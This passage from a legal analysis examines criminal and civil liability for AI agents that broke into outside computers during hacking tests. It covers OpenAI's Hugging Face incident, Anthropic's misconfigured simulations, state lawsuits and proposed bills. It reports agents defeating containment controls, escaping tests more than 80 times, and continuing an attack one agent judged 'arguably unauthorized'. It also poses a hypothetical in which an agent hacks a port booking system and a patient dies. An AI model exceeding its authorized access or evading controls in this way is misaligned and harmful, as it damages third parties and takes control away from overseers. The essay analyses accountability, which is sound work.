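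Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, is more doubtful. He thinks it would be a stretch to say these companies were trying to hack anyone. He also thinks that even if an agent acts intentionally, its intention will be hard to attribute to the company. Leonard Bailey, who once led the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not base a charge on the Act as it stands.

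Raj and Bailey have the stronger argument under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Zweiback describes a kind of fault that the evidence might eventually support, but the Act's main hacking offences do not punish it on its own. His view would fit a statute on endangering other people's computers.

Elimu Kajunju, a privacy and cybersecurity lawyer, told Johnson that only the first company whose agent hacked somebody can say it didn't know this could happen. After a second, third or fourth incident, he argued, a company that carries on is acting at least knowingly.

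Repeated incidents are good evidence that a laboratory was aware of a risk, but they do not show that its staff knew a particular agent was inside a particular company's computers. If a laboratory runs 10,000 tests a year, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of ending in a break-in, the chance of at least one break-in is above 99.99 per cent. A firm that builds skyscrapers for decades can be almost as certain that one of its workers will be injured, but prosecutors do not accuse it of injuring people knowingly. They ask whether it took proper care on the site where the worker was injured.

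Federal courts accept deliberate ignorance in place of knowledge. But OpenAI's responders did investigate the alerts they received, though not far enough. This rule would therefore help only if somebody had told them to stop looking.

At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports, they would read like an indictment with a confession attached. He is right, but an employee can have a guilty mind, and courts have no settled way of finding one in an AI agent.

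The FBI's director, Kash Patel, took a much narrower view. He told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", and should not punish those who lawfully build something that a criminal then alters. The first category would cover a developer comparable to a man who drinks in order to kill, but not a careless one. The second doesn't describe OpenAI, because no outside criminal had altered its models. Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke more broadly, promising to investigate anyone connected with AI who breaks the criminal law.

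### What officials have done

State officials acted first. On 4 August, fifteen state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve all its records of the incident (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also demanded that it stop this kind of testing until it could show it had the tests under control. Later that month, Alabama opened an investigation under its consumer-protection law and sent OpenAI a subpoena, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Alabama launches probe into OpenAI after agent hacks tech company during testing*.

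Republican US senator Josh Hawley began an inquiry on behalf of a subcommittee he chairs. In a letter to OpenAI, he called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had detected rogue behaviour (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He was using the word in its everyday sense. He also asked for documents and for answers to 16 questions by 1 October, including material on how OpenAI's leaders made their decisions. The request covers internal communications (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). These are the records most likely to show whether anyone was reckless in the legal sense.

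In September, while these inquiries were under way, OpenAI said that its agents had also accessed some data on US government websites, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data*. A prosecutor would want the date of every such incident, because if any happened after 20 July in tests with the same weaknesses, the company could no longer say that it had not known what its agents might do.

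Baker (2026) reported on 2 November, in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, that Delaware's Department of Justice had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. The department had approved the company's for-profit restructuring a year earlier.

California went furthest and sued on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, and later admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI replied that California was singling it out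 for a problem every major laboratory has found, and that it had published a detailed report and commissioned an independent one (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

California's civil lawsuit alleges unfair competition and public nuisance. The state is seeking a court order, the return of lost money, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation. It does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI intended a break-in, which helps explain why the most serious action so far is a civil suit. Some of the allegations could still help a prosecutor. If documents from the lawsuit show that a named manager knew about the earlier escapes and broke a written policy to keep the tests running, they would supply much of what the published timeline lacks.

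### Extending liability or removing it

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy responded with a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to AI agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) gives the bill's terms. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. A developer would be liable for failing to put reasonable safeguards in place if it knew, or had reason to know, what its system could do. The liability would be both criminal and civil.

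The provision on developers bases fault on the earlier act and does not treat the later one as intended. OpenAI plainly knew that its models could hack, since it was measuring how well they did it, so the main question at trial would be whether its safeguards were reasonable. But "had reason to know" describes ordinary negligence, and prison for that would be harsher than the *Model Penal Code*'s standard. Congress could fix this by adding the word "gross".

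The provision on operators has a different flaw. No court has found that an agent can be legally reckless, so judges would have to decide whether "reckless" refers to the operator. Bailey also doubts that a change would help, since a law like this is supposed to apply the same way whatever technology people use. The US Constitution also forbids retroactive criminal laws, so the bill could not cover what happened in July.

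A House bill would set security standards for companies to follow with their AI agents, according to *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026). Clear standards would make it easier to tell a careless test from an unlucky one.

Others in Washington are arguing about whether AI companies should be liable at all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI laboratories were asking for a "liability exemption" and that he opposed it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's call for new regulation puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House. Tucker compares the coming dispute to the one over Section 230, a 1996 provision that protects internet companies from liability for what users post on their sites.

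The comparison with Section 230 gives little support to an exemption here. A website that carries a defamatory post is passing on somebody else's words, whereas OpenAI was running its own agents on its own computers, in a test it had designed. The best argument for an exemption is that fear of lawsuits could discourage laboratories from testing dangerous abilities or admitting what went wrong. But a company can run thorough tests and still isolate them, and a full exemption would remove a reason to do so. Section 230 also does not affect federal criminal law, so a similar exemption for AI companies would remove civil claims and leave only criminal charges, which are very hard to bring under existing hacking law.

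### How Anthropic's incidents differ

The four break-ins by Claude models that Anthropic disclosed between 30 July and 9 September 2026 also happened during hacking tests, but those models had been told they were in a simulation. A mistake in the set-up had actually connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but did not try to hide what they were doing.

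Ohm's substitution of "employee" for "agent" gives a different result here. An employee whose manager says that every computer in an exercise is a dummy does not knowingly break into a real one, though ignoring signs that it is real may be careless. OpenAI's agents did not have this excuse. One of them noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and the attack continued.

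This difference matters less to the developers' guilt than it seems. Nobody at OpenAI was reading that agent's reasoning at the time, so the reasoning cannot prove what any person knew. The false instruction does not clear Anthropic either, because its staff were responsible for making it true. Someone who tells a friend, without checking, that a gun is unloaded may be at fault when the friend fires it.

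The companies may therefore be at fault for different reasons. A prosecutor would ask why nobody at Anthropic took the simple precaution of checking whether the test machines were connected to the internet. OpenAI had controls that its agents defeated, so its set-up alone looks less careless, but its staff had received warnings and restarted the tests. Meta has also blamed a faulty set-up for a similar break-in, and Google has reported one too. Since these disclosures, any laboratory that runs a hacking test without checking its connections will find it hard to call a resulting break-in unforeseeable.

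### What would make it the hard case

The rules on fault and knowledge are hard to apply to the Hugging Face break-in, but the case barely raises the problem of harm done long after a developer's last decision, because OpenAI was the developer, the deployer and the user at once.

| Fact | Hugging Face break-in | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| Control | OpenAI could stop the agents at any time | The developer has published the weights and cannot recall them |
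| Delay | Four days from the restart to the break-in | A year or more from the release to the harm |
| Setting | A test that OpenAI designed | A system that did not exist at the release |
| Task | Hacking | Ordinary work with no obvious danger |
| Choice of task | OpenAI | A customer the developer has never heard of |
| Warnings | Alerts on OpenAI's own network | Nothing reaches the developer after the release |

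The case would be hard if OpenAI had both lost control of the model and been unable to picture the setting in which it would do harm. A longer delay alone would not be enough. If OpenAI had left the same test running for eighteen months, it would have had all that time to notice and stop it, and the prosecutor's position would be stronger. Publishing the weights would not be enough either if the company had advertised the model for hacking and a buyer's copy attacked somebody the next day.

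Suppose OpenAI had published the research model in June 2026, after a team saw it reach the internet against its instructions. In 2028, a haulage company tells an agent running on its copy of the model to get a refrigerated lorry unloaded at a port, through a booking system that opened the year before. No slots are free, so the agent breaks into the system and cancels another company's booking. That company's load of insulin spoils in the heat, and a patient who depended on it dies.

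The observations from May 2026 would then be the prosecutor's main evidence. They would show that staff knew the model sometimes went outside its limits when it could not finish a task, which is close to what it did at the port. But they would not establish that anyone expected, or should have expected, the model to handle bookings on which lives depended. A hacking charge would be even weaker than it is now, because OpenAI's computers would not have been used in the break-in.
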